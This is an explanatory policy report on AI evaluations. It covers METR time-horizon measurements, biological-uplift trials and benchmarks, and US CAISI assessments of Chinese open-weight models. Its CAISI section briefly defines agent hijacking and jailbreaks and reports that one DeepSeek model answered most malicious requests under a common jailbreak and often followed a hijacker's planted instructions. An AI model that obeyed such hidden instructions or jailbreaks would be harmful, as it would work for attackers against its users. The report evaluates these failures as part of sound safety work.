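Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and b controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The fitting procedure finds the h and b that best match the model's successes and failures. Because the formula uses logarithms, going from one hour to two changes the exponent by the same amount as going from ten to twenty. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and the probability is one half.

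Suppose a model has h = 240 minutes and b = 0.6. To find its 80% horizon, set P to 0.8. Then b(log2 h − log2 t) must equal ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.386. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.31, so the 80% horizon is 240/2^2.31, or about 48 minutes. The same curve gives these probabilities:

| Human time for the task | Chance that the model succeeds |
|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% |
| 48 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
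| 8 hours | 35% |
| 40 hours | 12% |

The gap between the two horizons is typical. Kwa and colleagues found that 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. At 99%, the horizon in this example would be only about 70 seconds. METR does not publish 99% horizons, because estimating them would require many more very short tasks and a few broken tasks could ruin the estimate.

A model's chance of success on a particular task can be far from 50%, even when the task is as long as the model's 50% horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page that lists its estimates, gives the example of GPT-5, whose 50% horizon was about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

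### The trend since 2019

To measure progress, Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each model's horizon against its release date and fitted a straight line. The 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, from 2025. It doubled every 207 days, or about seven months, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. At the rates in that interval, the horizon grows by a factor of roughly 2.9 to 4.6 each year. The 80% horizon doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

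The interval comes from repeating the analysis 10,000 times on random resamples of the task families, tasks and runs. The results show that the slope is more certain than any single model's horizon. If the long tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, so the whole line moves up without getting steeper.

Extending the line gave a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Even if every horizon were ten times too high, the line would reach any given level only about two years later. The forecast is much more sensitive to changes in the growth rate, and there were already signs of such a change. Using only models from 2024, the doubling time was 143 days.

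METR expanded the suite to 228 tasks in January 2026 and named the new version Time Horizon 1.1. METR (2026) raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 and fixed or removed tasks with confusing instructions, faulty scoring or easy ways to cheat. It also moved its tests from its own software to Inspect. METR re-estimated the horizons of 14 models, and most of the new figures fell within the old confidence intervals.

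### When models outgrow the tasks

By February 2026, METR was reporting that even the expanded suite was nearly saturated. This is a serious problem because METR can fit the curve well only if the model fails often enough. When a model solves nearly everything, the task length at which its success rate would fall to 50% is longer than most of the tasks in the suite, and very different curves fit the results about equally well.

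Claude Opus 4.6 shows the effect. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 50 minutes on the original suite, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the method's authors. The estimate for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. At the long-run growth rate, moving from the bottom of that interval to the top would take about two years. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) treated the result as evidence of unexpectedly fast progress but did not take the number literally. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. Understanding AI quotes a blunter remark from Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

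Small choices in the analysis began to matter more as well. In March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20% but changed those of earlier models less. The essay *How to game the METR plot* points out that success on a few long tasks, through luck or overfitting, can raise a model's horizon considerably.

In May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its results, with a time horizon of "at least 16 hours" and an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, and METR now warns on its page that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable. The interval for Mythos Preview lies inside the one for Opus 4.6, but a paired comparison would be more informative than the separate intervals, as with the two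 rival models in the water-company test.

METR then turned to other evidence. In June it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to try to set an upper limit on what the model could do. METR reported that it could not set a limit by testing alone without more hard tasks. Based on all its evidence, it judged that Mythos 5 was probably unable to "fully and reliably automate" research and development on frontier projects lasting several weeks.

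METR's September assessment of Mythos 5.1 relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. METR had ten working days to run a few tests of its own. In November, METR called Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Anthropic's Fable 5.1 on tasks whose results are easy to verify, again relying partly on information from Anthropic. METR received no payment for either assessment. Anthropic could review and edit the text of both assessments before METR approved it.

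These judgements address the risk more directly than a number of hours does, but they are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can rerun METR's analysis of its public time-horizon data, but people outside METR and Anthropic can't check what an Anthropic employee said in an interview. METR came to depend more on the developer as models became too capable for its tests to measure well.

METR published longer and more open-ended tests on 20 November 2026. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) adds that these capabilities are also "getting harder to measure". The exponential trend continued for some capabilities, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models did worse on work that requires judgement. When METR asked models to design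 new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful, but they rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, compared with "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Few and uneven human timings

Every time horizon depends on METR's estimates of how long the tasks take people, and much of the evidence for those estimates is thin. People succeeded in only 286 of 558 attempts on HCAST and RE-Bench, and METR discards the times from failed attempts. In the original paper, 21 tasks had no human timings, so researchers estimated the times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a reanalysis by two statisticians at the University of California, Berkeley, reports that an expert's value replaces measured times for 29%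 of the tasks in the current version. Cotra says that METR has to guess the times more often for long tasks, which matter most for today's models. The tasks added in November are longer still.

In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the pseudonymous writer ErnestScribbler (2026) measured how much this matters. Allowing for uncertainty in the human times widened the confidence intervals of the horizons by 14%. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%, because tasks that many people fail are harder than the times of successful attempts suggest. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would raise or lower the horizons by a factor of 2.3. However, the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

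The doubling time is reliable only if errors in task length are about the same for short and long tasks. ErnestScribbler could not rule out that METR had assigned stronger people to the harder tasks, which would make long tasks look shorter than they are and distort the trend. An experiment in the original paper suggests that such a bias could be large. Kwa and colleagues applied their method to SWE-bench Verified, whose task lengths are estimates of how long someone who knows the code would need. The horizon doubled about every 70 days, compared with 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suspect that the estimates are too low for easy tasks in particular.

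Nguyen and Fithian found a different irregularity when they used data on 26 models to estimate how hard each task is for AI and compared that with the time it takes people. Tasks that take people longer are generally harder for AI, but difficulty hardly increases between about two and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. An official comparing two small models in this range could mistake a slight improvement for a large one. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially.

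### Cleaner tasks than real work

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The instructions are clear, scoring is automatic, and there are no colleagues to consult. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects to people sharing the plot as evidence that AI may soon replace much of the world's office work, because a suite of software tasks can't show that.

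METR agrees that the measure doesn't show this. In follow-up work, it found that time horizons were also growing exponentially in other fields, but their lengths differed widely from field to field. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude.

Kwa and colleagues also tested whether tidy tasks overstate what models can do. They rated the longer tasks on 16 features that make work messy, such as limited resources or a changing environment. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on messier and tidier tasks. This supports the trend in time horizons more than the horizon measured for any one model, and it covers only the degree of messiness found in METR's own suite.

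A second test used real repairs to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the models' performance was consistent with the contractors' times. So a model with a four-hour horizon has a 50% chance of completing a task that takes a newcomer four hours, but an experienced member of staff might need only 13 to 48 minutes for the same task. METR advises readers to think of its human times as those of a new hire or freelancer, and acknowledges that they probably overstate how long an expert would need in an ordinary job.

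Evidence from workplaces suggests an even larger gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of employees. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI has also reported that its models do worse on tasks its staff assign than on METR's original suite.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data OpenAI and Google have published about work inside the companies. For the same models at 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. The extrapolation gives 26.7 hours for the most capable models on 1 September 2026. Naam calculates that this is 133 times OpenAI's central estimate, which implies an estimate of about 12 minutes.

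Naam shows that nobody should read METR's trend as a forecast of what AI will do in an office, but the comparison has weaknesses. Naam derived the long horizons in it from scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. The 80% level is also very sensitive to tasks that no one could complete. If a quarter of the requests in a company are impossible or too vague to satisfy, no model can reach 80% at any length. Naam lists impossible tasks among critics' objections.

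### Hours of human work, not hours of machine work

The hours in a model's time horizon describe how long the tasks take a person. The most common misreading is that a model with an eight-hour horizon can work unaided for eight hours. METR says that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete, so the model might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. A long run of easy work also does not count as a long task. METR would treat a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could share the work.

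News reports add other errors. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said that AI was getting "twice as good" roughly every seven months. Doubling the horizon raises the chance of success by much less than that. In the example above, the model's success rate would rise from 50% to about 65% on four-hour tasks, and from 92% to 95% on 15-minute tasks. Newsroom America attributes a four-month doubling time to the original plot, for which METR gave seven months. A horizon that doubles every four months grows eightfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold if it doubles every seven.

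### Use by officials

Nguyen and Fithian write that the plot helped spur advocacy for slowing AI development, including by US Senator Bernie Sanders and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, before the subject became front-page news in the United States in summer 2026. UK AISI, a government body, publishes its own task-length trend.

A politician can correctly cite METR's plot as evidence that models are rapidly getting better at well-specified software tasks. Arguing for a slowdown also requires a risk model, because the plot doesn't show what harm a longer time horizon would make possible, or how soon.

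The trend is most useful for planning. If horizons double every seven months, a year-old test result describes models with horizons less than a third as long as today's best. A government can use the trend to decide how often to repeat its tests and when to start building harder ones, so that they are ready before it needs them. An unexpectedly long horizon is also a good reason to examine a model more closely.

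A time horizon isn't enough for an official to decide whether to hold back a particular model. In the water-company example, the relevant skill is exploiting remote-access software, but METR's figure averages over software, machine-learning and security tasks, and a model may be much better at one of these than another. Even an accurate figure for security tasks wouldn't measure the model's safeguards or the company's defences.

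The risk model also determines which success rate matters. A 50% rate could be enough for an intruder who can keep trying. But if the model always fails at a third of the tasks near its horizon, as GPT-5 did, retrying won't raise the share of those tasks it solves above about two-thirds. An agency that wants a model to process benefit claims may get only one attempt at each claim, so even 80% would be far too low.

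A law that set a threshold in hours would face the measurement problems of 2026. Opus 4.6 would have fallen below a 16-hour limit on its central estimate of 12 hours, even though its interval extended to 66. A corrected formula or a new set of tasks could move an unchanged model across the threshold. The law would have to specify the task suite, the success rate, what happens when the interval includes the limit, and how to treat models too capable for the suite to measure.

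Officials may not have an estimate when they need one. METR needs at least one to two weeks for a full measurement, partly because several people check the runs it flags for possible cheating. It doesn't test every model, and its page lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 among recent models without a time horizon. An official with only a few days to review a release would have to rely on the trend from earlier models, and couldn't tell from it whether the new model is an exception.

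## Biological risk: from expert question sets to trials with people

Software can't check whether a person could do dangerous laboratory work with a model's help, and nobody can safely test it directly, so evaluators use substitutes. Some write questions that only experienced virologists should be able to answer. Others give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks and see whether those with access to AI do better. In 2025 the two approaches gave very different impressions of the same generation of models.

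### How experts build a virology test

Li and colleagues released an early question set, WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy), in 2024. Its 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and cybersecurity cover knowledge close to what a weapon-maker would need but leave out the most sensitive details. Anyone can download WMDP, so the answers may be in newer models' training data. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

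Answers to the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which Götting and colleagues published in 2025, are much harder to guess. According to the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety report on a Meta programming model, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the Center for AI Safety developed the test. Dozens of virologists with doctorates contributed to the original 322 questions, which are about troubleshooting experiments. A similar question for bakers might show a photograph of a collapsed loaf, describe the recipe and ask which of seven explanations are true. Cookbooks seldom cover such problems, and bakers mostly learn to solve them through experience.

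Specialists first decide which skills matter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) explains that VCT covers methods that could serve both ordinary research and weapons work, but excludes explicitly hazardous material. For a companion set, the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, biosecurity experts chose pathogens that someone might use as weapons. Virologists then write the questions and other experts review them.

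The authors also try to avoid questions that a web search would answer, but this is hard to guarantee once a set is public. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports that a few participants found questions from two published sets in full online, which led the researchers to stop collecting data on one of the sets early. SecureBio keeps the VCT questions private.

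The last step is to measure how well experts do. In the expert baseline described by Zhang et al., people had 15 to 30 minutes to answer a question they had not seen before, and could use any resource except AI models and colleagues. Virologists averaged 22.1% on VCT questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% and did better than 94% of the virologists.

The experts' low average is partly due to the scoring. Each question lists 4 to 10 statements, and an answer counts as correct only if it selects every true statement and no false ones. Suppose a question has seven statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time. If the errors are independent, the virologist gets the whole question right 0.8^7, or 21%, of the time. Someone who judges each statement correctly 89% of the time scores 44%. A score twice as high as the experts' can therefore come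 from a much smaller advantage on each statement. Experts would probably also do better in their own laboratories, where they can ask a colleague.

Models that are neither at the frontier nor built for science can now match the virologists' scores. Meta's Code World Model scored about the same as the expert baseline, even though it did no better than other open models.

VCT scores from different reports are hard to compare because the question set has changed and many developers use only part of it. Meta tested its model on 101 questions that need no images. The Beam report describes a set of 279 questions, of which 172 need images, and gives results only for the other 107. Officials should check which questions each developer used before comparing the percentages.

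### What a question set can rule out

A high VCT score shows that a model can answer a virologist's question, but not that a novice could ask it, recognise a wrong answer or carry out the advice. The questions contain technical terms that a novice may not know, and someone whose experiment is failing may not be able to describe what went wrong. A malicious novice would also have to obtain materials and equipment, which no question set covers.

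Newer benchmarks are closer to real work, though they still don't test novices. *ABC-Bench* (2026) gives agents tasks that combine biology with software, and leading models match or exceed human experts on it. In one laboratory test, a model wrote instructions that a robot carried out successfully. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*, published in November 2026, introduces 100 tasks on interpreting raw experimental data. OpenAI built them because benchmarks based on images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results.

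Low scores are easier to interpret. If a model does much worse than virologists on virology questions, even after serious elicitation, it is unlikely to give a novice much expert help. Companies once used this argument to rule out risk. In a post published by METR (2026), one of the organisers of the main laboratory trial writes that the argument no longer works for frontier models, because they now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks.

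Evaluators can still use a saturated question set to clear weaker models and reserve expensive testing for the others. They can also use it to test safeguards. If a model answers most of the questions with its filters off and almost none with them on, the filters are blocking this kind of request, at least when the user makes no effort to get around them. But officials can't use a saturated set to judge how much more dangerous one frontier model is than another.

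### RAND's red-team study

Trials with people are the most realistic and demanding of the methods on RAND's list. In an early trial, published by RAND in January 2024, Mouton, Lucas and Guest asked 15 small teams to play attackers and write plans for a biological attack. Some teams had only the internet, while others also had one of two unnamed language models. Experts then judged how workable the plans were.

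The plans written with AI were not significantly better. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which compares the main uplift studies, gives a p-value of 0.64. This means that if AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time.

Fifteen teams are too few to detect anything but a very large effect. The models also refused some requests, so the study measured their safeguards along with their knowledge. The study is now mainly of historical interest because the models it tested came out before 2024. By late 2025, RAND's own benchmarking, by Dev and colleagues, found that leading models approached or exceeded expert performance on questions about molecular biology and genetics.

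### Eight weeks in a laboratory

The largest laboratory trial took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 of them to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Everyone first had four hours of training in using AI. The organisers then blocked AI tools for the internet-only group, including AI summaries in search results.

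The AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, with their safety classifiers switched off. GPT-5 became available about two weeks before the trial ended. Most of these models were about a year and a half old by December 2026.

Participants had up to 39 four-hour sessions to complete five tasks, which together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The virus was harmless. Nobody taught the participants any methods or told them which materials to use. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group each sample came from.

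The main outcome, registered in advance, was finishing the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Specialists and experienced forecasters had expected 27% and 12%.

Other results were more favourable to AI. It seemed to help most with growing cells, where 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger and statistically significant. However, leaving out people who dropped out can make the two groups less alike, so this comparison is weaker evidence. The researchers also tracked 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group than of the internet group reached the step.

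Hong and colleagues combined the results from all the tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely. Given the model's assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval). This analysis carries less weight than the registered outcome because the team chose it after seeing how few people had finished.

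Between the second and the eighth week, people in the AI group came to think AI was helping them less, while people in the internet group increasingly believed it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage on the core tasks and, in the next sentence, "a positive trend". Both statements are accurate, but a minister who hears only one will be misled.

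### Four successes against five

The main result doesn't show that AI had no effect, because so few people succeeded. The usual way to compare the groups is the risk ratio, which is the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it:

(4/77) / (5/76) = 0.79.

A ratio of 1 means no effect, and 2 means that AI doubles the chance of success. A common approximation for the two ends of the 95% interval is

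0.79 × exp(±1.96 × √(1/4 − 1/77 + 1/5 − 1/76)),

which gives 0.22 to 2.83. Hong and colleagues used a more accurate method and got 0.24 to 2.62. Either way, the data are consistent with AI cutting the success rate to a quarter, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

Almost all of the uncertainty comes from the terms 1/4 and 1/5, which depend on the number of successes. Recruiting more people therefore narrows the interval only if it produces more successes. With ten times as many people and the same success rates, there would be 40 successes against 50, and the interval would shrink to about 0.53 to 1.18, which would rule out a doubling.

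Suppose ten people in the AI group had finished instead of four. The success rate with AI would have been almost twice the rate without it, but the interval for that ratio would run from 0.71 to 5.5. Because the interval includes 1, which means no difference, the near doubling could not be distinguished from chance.

The organisers had planned for this problem, but they expected 18.8% of the internet group to finish, which was too high. At that rate, 75 people per group would have been enough to detect the effect they had in mind. At the actual rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A standard two-sided test would need about 320 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%. Easier tasks or a longer trial would also help, because more people would succeed.

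### Why AI helped more on screen than in the laboratory

Zhang and colleagues tested novices with models of the same generation on computer-based work. Their 57 participants attempted problems from eight task sets, including VCT, and had up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets with an expert baseline, they did better than experts who had used only the internet.

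The AI models often scored higher alone than when novices were using them. A novice can do well on a written question by passing on the model's answer, and some novices apparently replaced good answers with worse ones. Zhang and colleagues show that AI gives novices access to expert answers, but this is weaker evidence of what novices could do with those answers. The study's design was also weak because the ten participants who did the written questions alternated between working with and without AI instead of being randomly assigned, and all participants knew which condition they were in.

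One explanation for the difference between the two studies is tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn by practice and can't easily get from text. If this explanation is correct, better models won't help novices much until they can also teach these skills. But in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), with a team from SecureBio and RAND, reviewed the Active Site participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with AI and found that bad advice from the models was also to blame.

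The team looked at a task that began with a choice of materials, which participants could make entirely at a computer. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly because their requests included the right materials. According to their notebooks, many of them then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people used both the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempts, and 12 of them succeeded. The success rate at the practical stage was therefore 41% (12 of 29), not 21% (12 of 56).

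The 41% may be too high an estimate for all participants, since those who made the right choice may also have been more skilful. Still, many participants failed before their practical skills could matter. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift, which is reasonable, but nobody has yet shown this with a new group of novices.

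People with some university training in biology may be a greater concern than novices. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, suggests that they may benefit more from AI because they can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a trial in which biologists with doctorates planned work on paper. Those with AI scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet, though even the best plans were not fully workable. There seems to be no published laboratory trial with experts.

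### What an uplift trial should define, control and report

The US government has begun to write guidance on these studies. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) announced the first public draft of SP 2400-801 on 24 November. NIST is accepting comments until 22 February 2027, so the text may still change. "SI" is short for "super intelligence", the US government's new term for AI.

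Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) also propose rules in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*. They borrow four kinds of validity from the social sciences and add a principle of transparency. The Active Site trial shows what each means in practice.

| Question for the evaluator | The Active Site trial |
|---|---|
| Could the trial detect a real effect? (statistical validity) | About a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds |
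| Did AI cause the difference? (internal validity) | Random assignment and blind assessment, but participants chose which tasks to attempt |
| Do the tasks represent the danger? (construct validity) | Separate, partly simplified tasks, with materials supplied |
| Does the result apply to other people and models? (external validity) | Mostly undergraduates in the Boston area, using mid-2025 models |
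| Can outsiders check the work? (transparency) | Main outcome registered in advance; one pass mark lowered after the trial, before the team knew who was in which group |

Evaluators have to define "novice." Active Site accepted people with up to two weeks of relevant laboratory experience, and half of its participants were studying or had studied biological sciences. Ten participants in Zhang and colleagues' study came from subjects such as English and philosophy. AI might help these groups by very different amounts, so "novice uplift" depends on who counts as a novice.

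It is harder to control which AI people use. New models appeared while both studies were running, and the researchers added them, so people in the same group did not all have the same help. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Human-AI Evaluation*, interviewed 16 people who run such trials. One solution they describe is keeping versioned records of the systems participants use. Freezing the list of models would make participants' results easier to compare, but the findings would go out of date sooner.

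The choice of comparison group matters just as much. Comparing people who use AI with people who have only the internet measures how much AI adds in total. An official deciding whether to allow a new model's release needs to know how much it adds to the models people can already use. The trial should therefore give the comparison group existing AI models. Otherwise the measured effect of the new model will include help that was already available.

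A usable report also gives the number of successes in each group, since a ratio alone can mislead. Increases from 1% to 2% and from 40% to 80% have the same risk ratio but would mean very different things for public safety.

### Acting before the trials are conclusive

Developers have already acted on uncertain evidence. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3, a stricter set of safeguards than it had used before. According to Zhang and colleagues, the decision rested partly on trials in which novices planned how to acquire a biological weapon. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework* gives the uplift as 2.53 times for Opus 4 and 1.70 times for the smaller Sonnet 4. Zhang and colleagues criticise earlier uplift studies for having as few as eight to ten participants. Anthropic said at the time that it could no longer rule out that Opus 4 needed the stricter safeguards,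 but had not established that it did. In July 2025 OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent.

The Active Site trial then tested Opus 4, among other models, and found no significant effect on the core tasks. This gives some support to people who think that companies and governments overreact to benchmark scores. It doesn't prove that Anthropic was wrong, because planning on paper and working in a laboratory are different skills, and the trial couldn't rule out a doubling. The METR post says that several people lowered their estimates of the risk after seeing the results.

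The main argument for acting early is that trials are too slow. Four people worked on the Active Site trial for more than a year, but companies usually have only days or a few weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Safeguards can also take months to build, so a company that waits for a worrying result will not have them ready. The METR post recommends developing safeguards in advance and running large trials about twice a year, with benchmarks to cover the models released in between. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, which falls between the estimated costs of two sets of biology questions, VCT ($0.4 million) and LAB-Bench ($2.9 million).

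Acting early also has drawbacks. Filters that block dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones, and researchers who work on vaccines or disease are among the people most likely to ask those legitimate questions. The filters will hinder this research more as models become more useful to science. If the danger turns out to be small, those researchers will have lost time for little benefit.

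Much of the dispute is about who should bear the burden of proof. If a government acts only when a trial shows significant uplift, a company that wants to avoid restrictions has a reason to run small trials, which rarely detect a significant effect. If the government instead restricts a model until a trial rules out that it doubles people's chance of success, the company has a reason to run a large and careful trial, but few companies could finish one before a release. Under this second rule, the models in the Active Site trial would have stayed restricted, even though slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

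A sensible compromise depends on whether the release can be reversed. If a company keeps a model on its own servers, it can release it with cautious filters and loosen or tighten them when trial results arrive. The METR post accepts a few months of somewhat higher risk in such cases, provided that misuse is unlikely and the stakes are not too high. Nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have downloaded it, so the evidence has to be stronger before release.

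## The US government's reports on Chinese open-weight models

The US government can't stop a Chinese company from publishing a model's parameters, but it can decide whether federal agencies may use the model, what to tell American businesses about it, and how fast to prepare for the attacks it makes easier. CAISI published four evaluations relevant to these decisions between September 2025 and July 2026. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China and publish the results, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*.

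### From DeepSeek to GLM-5.2

In the first report, CAISI compared three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Each later report covered one new model: Kimi K2 Thinking from Moonshot AI, DeepSeek V4 Pro, and GLM-5.2 from Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI).

| Models | Published | Subjects besides capability | Headline finding | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Cost, agent hijacking, jailbreaks, censorship, adoption | Behind US models in performance, cost, security and adoption | Full report with a press release |
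| Kimi K2 Thinking | December 2025 | Censorship, adoption | Most capable Chinese model at its release, but behind leading US models | Short web page |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | Cost | About eight months behind the frontier | Web page with a methods appendix |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Agent hijacking, safeguards | Probably the most capable open-weight model at its release; similar to GPT-5.2 | 21-page report with a one-page summary |

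In agent hijacking, an attacker hides instructions in something an agent will read, such as an email, so that the agent works for the attacker. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a request it would normally refuse.

Capability is the only subject that all four reports cover, so an official can't use the series to track much else. CAISI measured censorship twice but added questions between the two tests, and it warns readers not to compare the two sets of scores directly.

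The short format also has risks. CAISI wrote that Kimi K2 Thinking was "only a modest improvement" on DeepSeek V3.1, "in particular" in cyber and mathematics. Yet in its table, Kimi scored 14 points higher on the cyber test CVE-Bench and about 7 points higher on both mathematics sets, but only 0.3 points higher on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro. Someone who read only the sentence would be misled about where Kimi had improved.

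### The Commerce Secretary's summary of the 2025 report

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick introduced the first report with the words "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind." That fairly describes the cyber results. GPT-5 solved 73.5% of the hacking challenges in Cybench, while V3.1, the best of the three DeepSeek models, solved 40%. On MMLU-Pro, however, GPT-5 scored 89.8% and V3.1 scored 89.0%.

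The claim is weakest for models that people can download. OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only American open-weight model in the report. In the table CAISI published with its Kimi evaluation, V3.1 scores higher than gpt-oss on six of eight benchmarks, and gpt-oss leads on the two cyber tests. A company that wanted to run a model on its own servers had no reason to conclude from these scores that the American option was better.

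Lutnick also called reliance on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI found serious weaknesses in DeepSeek's models. With a common jailbreak, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US reference models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as those built on leading US models to follow a hijacker's instructions. But these findings are about one company, and in July 2026 none of the publicly available hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on GLM-5.2, another Chinese company's model.

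CAISI's wording was more careful than the minister's. According to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, CAISI said that the measurements "are known to have methodological limitations" and that, by including a model, it was not claiming that the model was superior to any other.

The same article shows how numbers change as people retell them. NIST reported that one American model cost 35% less on average than V3.1 for similar performance, and Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini. MeriTalk wrote that DeepSeek cost 35% more, but the correct figure is about 54%, because $100 is 54% more than $65. MeriTalk also reported a 20% gap in solving tasks in general, though NIST gave that figure only for software and cyber tasks, where the gap was largest.

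### How CAISI laid out the GLM-5.2 report

Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) a month later. The assessment opens with a single page of findings and one chart. It compares the model with American models and gives their release dates. Overall, GLM-5.2 is similar to GPT-5.2 (December 2025), and in cyber it is similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 (February 2026). An agency that used GPT-5.2 over the winter therefore already has a good idea of GLM-5.2's overall capability.

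Each section of results then starts with a three-row table containing CAISI's overall assessment, the results behind it, and the developer's own claims. This separates judgements from measurements and shows where the company and the government disagree. For example, Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on coding. Directly under that claim, CAISI comments that GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose tasks no model could have seen in training. The third row is useful even when the developer has made no claims, since readers can then see that Z.ai, for instance, had published no results on cyber capabilities, hijacking or safeguards.

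CAISI uses "probably" for findings it can't fully establish, including the headline that GLM-5.2 was the most capable open-weight model at its release. The caution reflects how close its scores are to DeepSeek V4 Pro's. GLM-5.2 is ahead on six of the eight benchmarks for which both have scores, but on seven of the eight, the two models are within about 2 points of each other, which is well within the margin of error.

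"Probably" would be more useful with a number attached, since one reader may take it to mean 55% and another 90%. CAISI's wording is also inconsistent. It says in one place that GLM-5.2 is "probably more robust" to hijacking than other open-weight models, and in another that it "appears potentially more robust."

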